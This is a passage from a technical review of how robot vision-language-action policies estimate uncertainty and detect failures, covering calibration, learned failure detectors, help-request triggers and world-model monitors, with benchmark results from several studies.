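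Keller and colleagues build two versions, called heads. KV-CTX reads the output of the vision-language part of the policy. KV-DEC reads the last hidden layer of the part that generates actions, at the ninth of its ten rounds and always from the same starting noise. Both rescale the embeddings much as the Mahalanobis distance does, but they measure distance from individual demonstrations instead of from one average. A new observation in the gap between two clusters of demonstrations can therefore still count as unfamiliar. Keller and colleagues did not compare their heads with distance scores that take equally little compute, so it is unknown how much the Gaussian process itself contributes.

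The variance depends on the embeddings. If the policy's network gives a glass bowl and a steel bowl nearly the same embedding, the variance will be low for both, even if the robot has only handled steel. Low variance also doesn't mean that the policy learned the task from the nearby demonstrations.

### Propagating uncertainty from the last layer

Another way to avoid a second model is to estimate which other settings of the policy's weights would have fitted the demonstrations about as well. The Laplace approximation does this by placing a bell curve around each trained weight, which is wide if changing the weight hardly affects the training error and narrow if it affects the error a lot. This is impractical for hundreds of millions of weights, so most methods treat only the last layer as uncertain.

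It is difficult to carry this uncertainty through the rounds that build a chunk. An earlier method, BayesDiff, tracks the mean and variance of the half-finished chunk from round to round. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that BayesDiff's variance shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows, even though more rounds make the chunk more accurate.

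A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose each of T rounds applies 1/T of its correction, and an error in the last layer adds the same unknown amount e, with variance 1, to every correction. The finished action is then off by e, so its variance is 1 whatever T is. BayesDiff treats the errors as independent between rounds, so they partly cancel and it computes a variance of 1/T, which is 0.1 with ten rounds and 0.01 with a hundred.

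Coherent moment propagation (CoMP) also tracks C, the covariance between the half-finished action and the weight error. In the one-dimensional case, with δ = 1/T, the updates are

C_new = C + δ

P_new = P + 2δC + δ²

where P is the variance of the action. Starting from zero, P equals (iδ)² after i rounds and reaches exactly 1 at the end. Without the middle term, P would end at 1/T. The full method uses matrices and also accounts for how each correction depends on the chunk so far.

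On simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the variance that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured by running thousands of weight settings, and CoMP matched that variance to within 0.2%. The close match confirms CoMP's arithmetic but doesn't show whether uncertainty in the last layer is a good guide to what the policy doesn't know.

Two results cast doubt on uncertainty estimates taken from a policy's unmodified last layer. Römer and colleagues found that a last-layer Laplace approximation ranked tasks much less accurately than a second fine-tuned policy, though they used a simpler form of the approximation. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues made instructions vaguer while keeping the images fixed, nearly all the scores computed from a single policy stayed flat. A last layer that only has to produce movements can discard differences in wording. When the layer also received the policy's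 image, language and joint embeddings, with their weights set to zero so that the actions didn't change, all but one of the scores rose as instructions became vaguer. Part of that rise may reflect ambiguity, which more demonstrations would not remove.

With these extra inputs, the better of CoMP's two versions had balanced accuracy comparable to other single-policy scores on one simulated benchmark and the highest, 79%, on another. Ensembles of two trained policies still led on the first. When used to choose demonstrations, CoMP raised success by an average of 3.5 percentage points over random selection, more than a two-policy VFD did. Several older scores came close once they had the same extra inputs, so a good part of the improvement comes from the inputs. CoMP runs the action network on 701 versions of each SmolVLA chunk in every round and took 3.4 seconds per decision, so it is better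 suited to choosing demonstrations than to monitoring a moving arm.

### One policy against two on the same tasks

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues repeated Römer and colleagues' study of SmolVLA on LIBERO-10 and added their own heads. The table shows averages over three training runs. The first column is the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure across tasks, the second is the policy's success rate after 75 requested demonstrations, and the third is the computing time needed to score 500 starting positions.

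| Score | Policies needed | Correlation | Final success | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 64.4% | 13.8 |
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 8.9 |
| Random selection | 1 | – | 54.7% | – |

KV-CTX was about 50 times faster than VFD at scoring and did at least as well on the other two measures. Choosing demonstrations over 15 rounds took about 15 GPU-minutes with KV-CTX and 15 GPU-hours with VFD, mostly to train the second policy. Three training runs are too few to show that one score is better than another, or that they are equally good.

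VFD's lead over GU in choosing demonstrations, the basis of the 22% saving, did not reappear in the replication. The policy trained with GU finished at almost the same level as in the original study, while the one trained with VFD finished about five points lower. Keller and colleagues suggest that the difference may just be variation between training runs.

Another problem with the comparison with random selection is that the procedure can request a demonstration the policy already has. Of the 75 requests, random selection yielded 46 new demonstrations on average, GU 63 and VFD 69. The kernel heads yielded 75, because the variance at a stored embedding drops to its minimum as soon as the head is refitted. Some of the advantage of uncertainty over random selection therefore comes from avoiding duplicates, which a list of past requests would also do.

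### What the benchmark rewards

Keller and colleagues added a deliberately crude reference score, 1/(1+n), where n is the number of demonstrations of a task in the training data. The score does not depend on the camera, the scene or the policy, yet its correlation with failure was 0.82, higher than that of any learned score in the study.

The design of the benchmark explains this. At the start, the policy has seen three of the ten tasks. It succeeds in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always fails at the other seven. Any score that separates seen tasks from unseen ones therefore looks excellent. At this stage, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, while repeatable differences between starting positions within a task accounted for only 3% to 7%.

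After ten rounds of added demonstrations, within-task differences accounted for 20% to 25%, but much of the rest was chance variation between repeat runs. The scores were still little better than guessing at predicting which starting positions within a task would lead to failure, with AUROCs of 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX and 0.55 for VFD.

Recognising thin training data is useful when nobody can count the relevant demonstrations, as when a robot meets a kind of drawer that no task label describes. But a household mostly needs to know whether a robot that has loaded dishwashers before will fail on this attempt. A correlation of 0.71 or 0.77 across ten tasks gives almost no evidence about that. Keller and colleagues recommend that future studies report a demonstration count as a reference, run each starting position several times, and vary conditions within each task in ways known to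 matter.

### Changing the camera, the instruction and the robot's state

They followed their own advice with policies trained on all ten tasks. They altered the starting scene in 17 ways and measured how well each score separated altered scenes from normal ones within the same task. Separate heads for each camera, the instruction and the joint readings detected many changes cleanly. The wrist camera's head reached an AUROC of 1.00 when that camera was blacked out, and the instruction head reached 1.00 when the instruction was translated into German. A single typo in a word that didn't name an object also gave 1.00, so a perfect AUROC does not mean that a change matters.

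Averaged over all 17 changes, KV-DEC reached 0.86, KV-CTX 0.81 and VFD 0.80. All three did poorly when the robot's reported gripper position was off by 3 cm. In that case, VFD and KV-DEC reached 0.62 and KV-CTX 0.50, while the head for joint readings reached 1.00.

The separate heads had the opposite weakness. Keller and colleagues gave the policy a familiar instruction from another task, which named objects that weren't in the scene. Every input looked normal on its own, and each head was at 0.50. Scores computed after the policy had mixed its inputs detected the mismatch, with 1.00 for KV-DEC and 0.97 for VFD.

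They also introduced changes 100 steps into a run. KV-CTX detected the addition of "do not" to the instruction with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for VFD. All three scores barely detected a bump that shifted the main camera by 2 cm and 3 degrees, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58. These tests used only two starting positions per task, and they show whether a score reacts to a change, not whether it warns of a failure.

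### A stronger policy in place of a person

To test whether uncertainty shows when a robot should seek help, Keller and colleagues replaced the human helper with a stronger policy, the supervisor. They ran both policies three times from every starting position. If the robot succeeds from a given start with probability p and the supervisor with probability s, handing over that start changes the expected success rate by s − p. With a good uncertainty score, the robot hands over the starts where this gain is largest.

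Suppose the robot succeeds in 58% of starts and the supervisor in 71%, and the supervisor can take 30% of them. Choosing those starts at random raises overall success to about 62%. If choosing them by the score selects starts where the supervisor's success rate is 40 points higher than the robot's, overall success reaches 70%. Keller and colleagues summarize the improvement across all possible supervisor shares in one number, which is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect hindsight.

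On the original LIBERO-10 starts, KV-DEC scored 0.51, VFD 0.48 and the simple demonstration count 0.52. When the scores were used to choose among starts of the same task after ten rounds, KV-DEC reached 0.11 and VFD 0.07. These within-task figures rose to 0.46 and 0.40 under changed cameras, wordings and readings, where the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of change. When synonyms replaced the object names, the supervisor succeeded in 68% of runs and the robot in 27%. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% and the robot in 0%. When most of the target object was hidden from the main camera, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the robot, so handing over would have been a mistake.

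Unlike this supervisor, a person in the same room would not be confused by a synonym or a dark wrist camera, and would succeed at almost everything in these tests. The gain from calling them would then be close to 1 − p, the robot's chance of failing, so the score's ability to predict failure would matter most. Both scores predicted failure far better under the staged changes than on ordinary starts, with within-task AUROCs of 0.79 for KV-DEC and 0.75 for VFD. A remote operator who sees only the robot's cameras would also lose the wrist view, and might be more like the supervisor.

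The tests also left out the drawbacks of consulting a supervisor. The supervisor took over before the robot had moved, so there were no half-finished grasps, no delays while someone stopped other work, and no wrong answers. The robot did not need an uncertainty threshold for requesting help, because the method ranked all the starting positions by uncertainty and gave the most uncertain share to the supervisor. A robot in a home would need one, because it meets its tasks one at a time and has to decide on each before it has seen the rest.

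## Detectors and confidence scores trained on labelled failures

A detector trained on both successful and failed runs can learn which signs come before a failure, rather than only measuring how unusual a run looks. With enough labelled runs, an engineer can also turn its score into a probability of failure.

### SAFE: one detector for many tasks

A separate detector for each task doesn't suit a VLA, because people can give it a new instruction at any time. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained one detector on several tasks and tested it on others, without first collecting any rollouts of those tasks. The detector takes the policy's hidden state as input, which is the list of numbers in the policy's final layer just before the policy turns them into an action.

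They tried two small networks. The simpler one scores each planning step by itself and keeps a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e_t is the hidden state at step t, g is a two-layer network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. Each rollout needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. The other network, an LSTM, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs one number between 0 and 1.

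Suppose the simple network outputs a score of 0.1 at each of the first ten steps, for a total of 1.0. The gripper then drops a pot and the next two steps score 0.9 each, which takes the total to 2.8. If the threshold at that step is 2, the robot stops. The total can never go down, so a robot that picks the pot up again keeps its high total.

Neither output is a probability of failure. The running total can reach the number of steps. Both networks are trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, so the LSTM learns to score rollouts as if half of them failed.

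### Results on seen and unseen tasks

In the LIBERO-10 simulator, Gu and colleagues held out three of the ten tasks at random and trained on rollouts of the other seven. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robots, and held out one task in four for each robot. The physical test used a Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They held out three of these tasks and used 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

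The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run until the time limit, so a detector that only tracked elapsed time would look perfect. To correct for this, the researchers scored every rollout of a task only up to the length of that task's shortest rollout.

The table gives AUROC for the simple network, with the best competing score on the unseen tasks.

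| Policy and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best competitor, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Most of the gaps between SAFE and the best competitor are small compared with the variation across random choices of held-out tasks (a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points). On the physical robot, the best competitor stored hidden states from successful and failed rollouts and measured whether a new state was closer to the successes or the failures. It scored 0.60 compared with SAFE's 0.64, so much of the signal was available without training a network.

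The drop from 0.87 to 0.64 on the physical robot matters most for home use. In LIBERO, π0-FAST usually failed the same way, when its planned movements became unstable and the arm drifted out of the camera's view. This looks much the same whether the task involves a pot or a mug. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures in the physical tasks were more varied. When they plotted the hidden states, failures and successes were not clearly separate.

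A conformal band calibrated on successful attempts at the seen tasks sets the alarm threshold. For unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five benchmarks.

With π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. There was no mistake to detect yet, so the detector must have been responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such an early alarm could prevent a broken glass in a home, but it doesn't show whether the detector would notice a slip. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, so it could easily run on a moving robot.

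### Confidence from action tokens

A person deciding whether to stay in the room would find "70% likely to succeed" more useful than a SAFE score of 2.8. Zollo and Zemel get such a number for policies like OpenVLA by averaging token probabilities. OpenVLA produces seven tokens at each step, one for each dimension of the action, which together set the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open.

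If the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to its choice for one rotation, 0.9 to each of five other dimensions and 1.0 to the gripper, its average confidence is 6.1/7, or about 0.87, which nearly hides the doubtful rotation. Using the lowest probability instead would expose it, but one doubtful dimension often doesn't affect the outcome, and across the four models in the study this change roughly doubled the average calibration error, from 0.137 to 0.270.

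These probabilities may not match the success rate, because the policy is trained to predict the demonstrator's next action. Zollo and Zemel compared probabilities from before the robot's first movement with success rates for 22 combinations of model and task set in LIBERO. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The worst case was OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 53% of runs and had a Brier score of 0.398. Predicting 53% for every run would have given a better score of 0.249. UniVLA, another VLA, erred in the opposite direction on one task set. It succeeded in 97% of runs, and its calibration error of 0.16 came almost entirely from too little confidence.

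### A worked reliability table

A reliability table shows what calibration can and cannot repair. Suppose an engineer sorts 200 rollouts by confidence into four groups of 50.

| Stated confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 0.85 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

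The expected calibration error is the average gap, 0.17. The Brier score has two parts:

Brier = average of gap² + average of rate × (1 − rate) = 0.031 + 0.210 = 0.241

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. The second part would be zero if the runs in each group either all succeeded or all failed. The robot succeeded in 126 of the 200 runs, so a constant confidence of 63% would score 0.233, slightly better than the robot's own confidence.

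Platt scaling fits the curve σ(6.2c − 4.4) to these runs, where c is the stated confidence. The average gap falls below 0.01, and the Brier score falls to about 0.21. The second part doesn't change because the curve keeps the runs in the same groups. A rule to call a person when the estimated chance of success is below 50% would never have called anyone using the raw confidence, but using the rescaled confidence it would have called someone for the lowest group, in which 29 of 50 runs failed.

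Now suppose the robot moves to a home where every group succeeds 20 percentage points less often, but its stated confidence stays the same. The group that the curve puts at 0.56 succeeds in only 36% of runs there, and the robot still doesn't call for help.

### Rewording the instruction and scaling each dimension

Prompt ensembles can reduce calibration error without any labelled runs. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The policy computes a confidence for each rewording and uses the average as its confidence, but the robot still acts on the original instruction. For OpenVLA, this cut calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053, from 0.060 to 0.036 and from 0.151 to 0.116 on three sets of tasks. It made little difference for the other three models, which they tested on one set. UniVLA's error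 fell from 0.162 to 0.157, and MolmoAct's rose slightly. Brier scores improved much less, because averaging changes the level of confidence more than it improves the ranking of runs.

Labelled outcomes can also be used to calibrate each action dimension separately. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate Platt curve to each of the seven dimensions and averaged the results, using 100 of the 500 runs for fitting and the rest for testing. This consistently gave a lower calibration error than fitting one curve to the overall confidence, by almost 20% in some cases. The fitting and test runs came from the same simulated tasks, so the results don't show whether the curves would stay accurate elsewhere.

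Within a task, calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through and then levelled off or rose again. At the halfway point the policy has seen more of the scene, and the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs is usually widest. Later, after the robot has knocked over a wine bottle, for example, the policy can still have high confidence in its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

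### Learning the chance of success step by step

To get a confidence score that drops when something goes wrong, such as the bottle falling, an engineer can train a network to predict the outcome from everything that has happened so far. The simplest way is to give every step of a rollout the same label, 1 for success or 0 for failure. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) instead use a long-standing method from reinforcement learning, which trains a network to predict future reward, called the value. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the value at any moment is the chance of eventual success. They prove that this value is the prediction with the lowest expected Brier score at each step.

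Temporal-difference training moves each prediction towards the next one, and only the last prediction towards the actual outcome:

loss = Σ_(t<T) (f(h_t) − f(h_(t+1)))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here h_t is the information available to the network at step t, f is its prediction, T is the last step and y is the outcome. Each update holds the later prediction fixed so that only the earlier one changes.

Suppose a robot tries to move a bowl in four runs. The bowl starts on the left in two runs, and both succeed. It starts on the right in the other two, and one succeeds. In all four, the gripper at some point holds the bowl firmly. Training directly on outcomes gives a success probability of 1.0 for a left start and 0.5 for a right start, each based on two runs. Temporal-difference training gives 0.75 for the firm grip, because three of the four runs succeeded from there, and then moves both starting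 predictions towards 0.75. If only the grip affects what happens next, 0.75 is the better estimate because it is based on all four runs. But if a right start leads to a weaker grip that the network's inputs don't reveal, averaging the runs hides a real difference between the two starts.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained SAFE's LSTM this way, using the same hidden states. The table compares this version with the original SAFE-trained version. Both were tested on unseen tasks, and the results are averaged over 21 random choices of held-out tasks. A lower Brier score is better. The WidowX and Franka are physical robots.

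| Policy and setting | Brier, original | Brier, temporal-difference | AUROC, original | AUROC, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

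The Brier score improved in five of the six settings, but ranking improved clearly in only two. Some of the Brier gain may come from replacing a training method that was never meant to produce probabilities. On the Franka, exactly half the rollouts were successes by design, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The original detector did worse than that, and the new one did moderately better. The gain also depended on the network. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a simpler network on the same Franka tasks, AUROC fell from 0.59 with outcome training to 0.51 with temporal-difference training, no better than guessing.

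The method also works on action probabilities alone, so it can be used with commercial policies that hide their internal states. For OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, this version scored 0.197 on unseen tasks, better than the 0.218 from hidden states. The method needs outcome labels because a policy can be uncertain about things that don't affect success. For example, if demonstrators opened and closed the empty gripper at random on the way to a cup, the policy will be unsure of the gripper command at those moments.

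The unseen tasks in these tests still took place in familiar environments. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a predictor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 to the physical WidowX robot without retraining, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, which is much worse than the score from predicting 50% every time. They list this as a main limitation of the method. Moving from one home to another would be a smaller change than moving from a simulator to a different robot, but the result shows that a predictor that copes with new tasks can still give worthless probabilities in a new environment.

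### Triggers for asking a person

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small network to decide at each planning step whether π0-FAST should ask for help. The policy writes each action chunk as a sequence of tokens, and the network reads four numbers for every token instead of one average for the whole chunk. Two are the entropy of the token's probabilities and how improbable the chosen token was. The method computes the other two from the policy's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, by treating those scores as amounts of evidence.

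One of these, the epistemic part, is K/(A + K), where K is the number of candidate tokens and A is their total evidence. With two candidates, evidence of 9 and 1 gives 2/12, or 0.17, while evidence of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 2/3, or 0.67. The probabilities are 90% and 10% in both cases, but the second has much less evidence. As with FUSE, "epistemic" is a loose term here.

Karli and colleagues compared two ways of labelling a robot arm's rollouts in a toy kitchen. For strong labels, a person watched each rollout and marked every step at which the planned action did not advance the task. For weak labels, the person recorded only whether the rollout succeeded. Training on weak labels assumes that a successful rollout never needed help and that a failed one needed it at least once, so a rollout's score depends mostly on the steps that seem most likely to need help.

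On 160 rollouts in familiar arrangements, the network trained on strong labels caught 78% of the steps that a person had marked as needing help, and the one trained on weak labels caught 19%. In 469 rollouts with moved or unfamiliar objects, these figures fell to 43% and 10%. The strong labels also led to more interruptions, averaging 0.71 requests per successful run, compared with 0.12 for the weak labels. In failed runs, the first request came at about step 6 with strong labels and step 8 with weak ones. These scores measure whether the requests matched the labels, not whether answering them would have rescued the run.

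The study also tested a conformal threshold on entropy alone, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It missed 18% in familiar object arrangements but 25% in changed ones, which exceeded the limit. Even in familiar arrangements, the threshold was not very useful, because it flagged so many harmless steps that only about half of its decisions were correct.

Karli and colleagues also applied their triggers to LIBERO, which has different tasks, using a separately trained copy of π0-FAST. They counted a failed run as caught if the network asked for help at any step. The network trained with strong labels on the 160 familiar kitchen rollouts caught 39% of failed runs. Adding the rollouts with changed objects raised this to 72%, while a network trained in LIBERO caught 91%. This suggests that varied training data helps a detector transfer, and that patterns in token uncertainty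 may carry over between copies of a policy. Some of the success may be due to run length, since failed LIBERO runs last longest and give the trigger more chances to go off.

### What the labels cost

Failures take longer to collect as policies improve. If a policy fails one time in five, collecting 30 failures takes about 150 attempts per task, or nearly 2,000 for 13 tasks like those in the Franka test, and someone has to reset the scene each time. Gu and colleagues excluded a Coke can pickup task from their SimplerEnv tests because π0 succeeded in 98% of attempts. At that rate, 30 failures would take about 1,500 attempts.

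Labels can also be ambiguous. When Gu and colleagues asked people to mark the moment of failure in recorded rollouts, some cases were unclear. A robot that freezes may recover, and one that keeps missing a grasp may succeed on its next try. Outcome labels avoid this problem but don't record quality, so a robot that delivers the bowl after knocking over the salt still counts as successful. Zollo and Zemel point to a 2025 study by Valle and colleagues that compared uncertainty and quality metrics for VLAs with people's judgements of how well the robot did a task. A detector trained on such judgements could flag clumsy successes as well as failures, but each judgement takes longer to make than a yes-or-no label.

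Changing the policy can make the labels out of date. In SimplerEnv, Gu and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each of two versions of π0 because the two versions' hidden states were not comparable. A company that updates its robots' policy every month might therefore have to collect new rollouts every month to train a detector that reads hidden states.

Failure rates can also differ between laboratories and homes. A detector trained on the Franka data, where half the rollouts failed, would learn that rate. If the robot fails 10% of the time in a home, and its failures and successes look just as they did in the laboratory, then by Bayes' rule a stated failure chance of 50% should be 10%, and a stated 80% should be 31%. An engineer who knows the home's failure rate can make this correction.

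No such correction exists for new kinds of failure. A laboratory rollout starts with the objects in place and has a fixed time limit, so it contains no failures caused by a child moving the bowl or a drawer sticking in damp weather. Failures from the home would be the best training data, but they accumulate slowly. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and fails 5% of them yields about 30 labelled failures a month across all its tasks, and only if someone in the household reports each one.

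## Predicting failure with world models and progress estimators

A household robot collects labelled failures slowly, but every rollout, labelled or not, records what followed each action. A world model is a network that learns from these recordings to predict what the robot will observe after given actions. Most world models in this section predict an embedding of the next images instead of the images themselves, which takes less computation and leaves out details such as the grain of the table.

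Failure detectors use world models in two ways. Some compare the predicted camera images with the ones that arrive. Others predict the result of the policy's planned actions and classify that result before the robot carries them out. A progress estimator rates how far the task has advanced, so that an alarm can go off when the rating stalls or falls. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does not count a progress estimator alone as a world model, because it rates a situation without predicting how it will change.

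### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Huang and colleagues trained the world model in their surgical monitor only on successful demonstrations. It takes four recent frames and the next four commanded actions, and learns which embeddings can plausibly follow. Like the density score logpZO, it turns each real outcome into noise ε with a flow-matching network, and the score is the squared length of that noise:

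r = ‖ε / σ‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise during training.

Suppose only the needle's height matters and σ is 1. After a command to lift, the network predicts 10 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so a height of 5 mm corresponds to noise of −5 and a score of 25. When the gripper pulls on soft tissue, the network also predicts 10 mm, but with a standard deviation of 5 mm because tissue stretches unevenly. A height of 5 mm then scores 1, although the raw prediction error is 5 mm in both cases.

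This distinction made a large difference in the tests. With the wrist camera, the noise-based score caught 95.6% of the 320 failed rollouts, while plain prediction error from the same world model caught only 19.7% and raised false alarms in 6 of 80 successes. The policy produced 90 of the failures by itself, and the researchers caused the other 230, for instance by forcing the gripper open or moving the tissue.

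The policy's own failures, which are closer to what a robot in use would produce, were caught less often than staged ones (88% compared with 99%). The fixed camera caught only 46% of all failures and missed all 20 cases in which the gripper held the needle insecurely, while the wrist camera caught 18 of them. Without the commanded actions as input, the wrist camera's detection rate fell to 83%.

The scores of both world-model monitors trained only on successes can return to normal while the failure is still in progress. Each monitor compares the present with the moments just before it, so after a needle is dropped, the model correctly predicts that it will stay on the table. Huang and colleagues suspect that their score is weaker when the history is already abnormal. When the needle started in an unusual place, the fixed camera's score caught 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO, which does not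 use history, caught 19.

Ward and colleagues recorded a similar effect on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot from over 7,000 miles away, so these runs do not come from a learned policy. The world model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next embedding, and the alarm score is the average standard deviation. In one failed run, the score climbed while the robot strained at a cable that was already plugged in, before the cable dropped. The score returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, so a robot using it would have to keep the alarm on until someone cleared it. The score also rose during three aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were not failures but were rare in the training data.

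Ward and colleagues classified 92.0% of test runs correctly with this score, 89.3% with logpZO and 87.9% with prediction error. The test set had only 7 successes and 9 failures, so one run changes accuracy by about six percentage points and the ranking of the three scores is uncertain. They aimed for false alarms in at most 15% of successes. With 7 successes for calibration, the conformal method could not have guaranteed a false alarm rate below 12.5%.

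The two studies disagree about whether a world model's uncertainty is a good alarm. Huang and colleagues adapted the score to their surgical tasks, using the spread of 16 sampled predictions, and it caught only 4% of failures through the wrist camera. The adaptation may account for part of this, because their network does not output standard deviations directly. But the score also never uses the new image, which is a basic weakness. It measures how hard the next moment is to predict, so it can miss a needle that slips at a moment that is usually easy to predict.

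### Tracking objects instead of images

Rolland and colleagues' monitor, Robot-WATCHDOG, first reduces the video to a graph. Each node is an object or the gripper, with its position and velocity in the image, and each edge holds the distance and direction between two nodes. The graph keeps lighting and background out of the score and exposes mistakes such as picking up the wrong item, where both the movement and the picture look normal.

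They compared two scores on these graphs. One comes from a network that predicts where the objects will move next and treats its error as the alarm signal. The other makes no prediction. It measures how far each object is from the nearest path that object took in the demonstrations, and adds a penalty when objects stop moving together as they normally do:

penalty = Σ |ρ_ij − ρ̄_ij|, summed over pairs of objects i and j

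Here ρ_ij is the correlation between the movements of two objects so far, and ρ̄_ij is its value in the demonstrations. The penalty matters when the robot carries an empty gripper to the plate. The bowl it left behind is still at the start of its demonstrated path, so its distance from that path is almost zero. But if the correlation between the gripper and the bowl is normally 0.9 and is now near 0, the penalty rises by about 0.9.

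Over four tasks from a public benchmark, the direct comparison had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the prediction network and 0.44 for the best earlier method. On two new tasks, the figures were 0.81, 0.65 and 0.35. The prediction network was better only when objects moved along a conveyor belt, where the timing of events varied. Training a model of how objects move therefore isn't always worthwhile when a few dozen demonstrations provide a reference.

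However, the method needs objects it can track separately, so Rolland and colleagues left out six of the benchmark's ten tasks, which involved cloth, liquids or other things that are hard to track this way. The method also measures distance from paths demonstrated in a fixed workspace. In a home where the bowls are on a different shelf, every position would be far from those paths before the robot had done anything wrong.

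### Predicting a grasp before the gripper closes

Comparing a prediction with new images reveals a failure only after it has begun. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) instead evaluates a grasp half a second before the gripper closes, while the object is still untouched.

1. The software scans the planned action chunk for the command that closes the gripper, and waits until that command is 15 frames away, or 0.5 seconds.
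2. A world model takes the latest images from three cameras and the planned actions, and predicts 30 frames ahead, one frame at a time. Its last prediction, an embedding z, describes the scene half a second after the gripper closes.
3. A logistic regression turns that embedding into a failure score, P(fail) = σ(w·z + b), where σ is the S-shaped curve from Platt scaling.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot stops with its gripper open.

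The world model learns from unlabelled recordings of policy runs and human operation. Only the weights w and b need labelled grasps, about 250 for each type of object.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 50 live grasps for each of four objects. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds and then carried on, which showed whether the grasp would have failed.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps stopped | AUROC | Threshold |
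|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.487 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.97 | 0.022 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.93 | 0.519 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.613 |

Overall, the monitor caught 87% of the failed grasps and stopped 12% of the good ones. P(fail) cannot be read as a literal probability, because the robot gave up on a box at a score of 2.2% and reached for a towel at 60%. Zheng and colleagues chose each threshold on separate validation grasps of the same object. The thresholds already differ between objects on one table, so there is little reason to expect them to hold in another kitchen.

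Predicting the future added information. The same kind of regression on the current images alone had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. When it also received the planned actions, it almost matched ContactGuard on boxes (0.963 compared with 0.966) and towels, but was well behind on cups and pencils. When the researchers kept the images from successful grasps but swapped in planned actions from failed ones, the failure score rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object, so the score reflects the planned actions as well as how the scene looks.

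Scores trained only on successful runs were much less reliable at this moment. FAIL-Detect's AUROC for boxes was 0.28, so failed grasps usually looked more normal than successful ones. SAFE, which learns from labelled failures, reached 0.90 on boxes and 0.76 to 0.82 on the other objects.

### Following a task over thousands of steps

ContactGuard evaluates about one second of movement, which is not enough for a task with many stages. A bowl on the table is normal before a grasp, a bad sign after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has put it down. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a record of the whole run.

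Each time the policy plans a chunk, Foresight passes the last eight frames and the planned actions to V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose image encoder was trained on internet video. The researchers keep this encoder fixed and use their own robot rollouts to train the part that predicts the effects of actions. The world model outputs 1,408 numbers that describe the expected scene. A small transformer then takes all predictions since the start of the run and outputs a failure score. Its only training labels are the rollouts' final outcomes, and a time-varying conformal band sets the threshold for predicting failure.

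The researchers tested Foresight in three simulators with increasingly long tasks. The table lists its balanced accuracy and AUROC beside the best competing result for each metric. Step counts are averages over successful runs.

| Simulator | Steps per run | Balanced accuracy | Best competitor | AUROC | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
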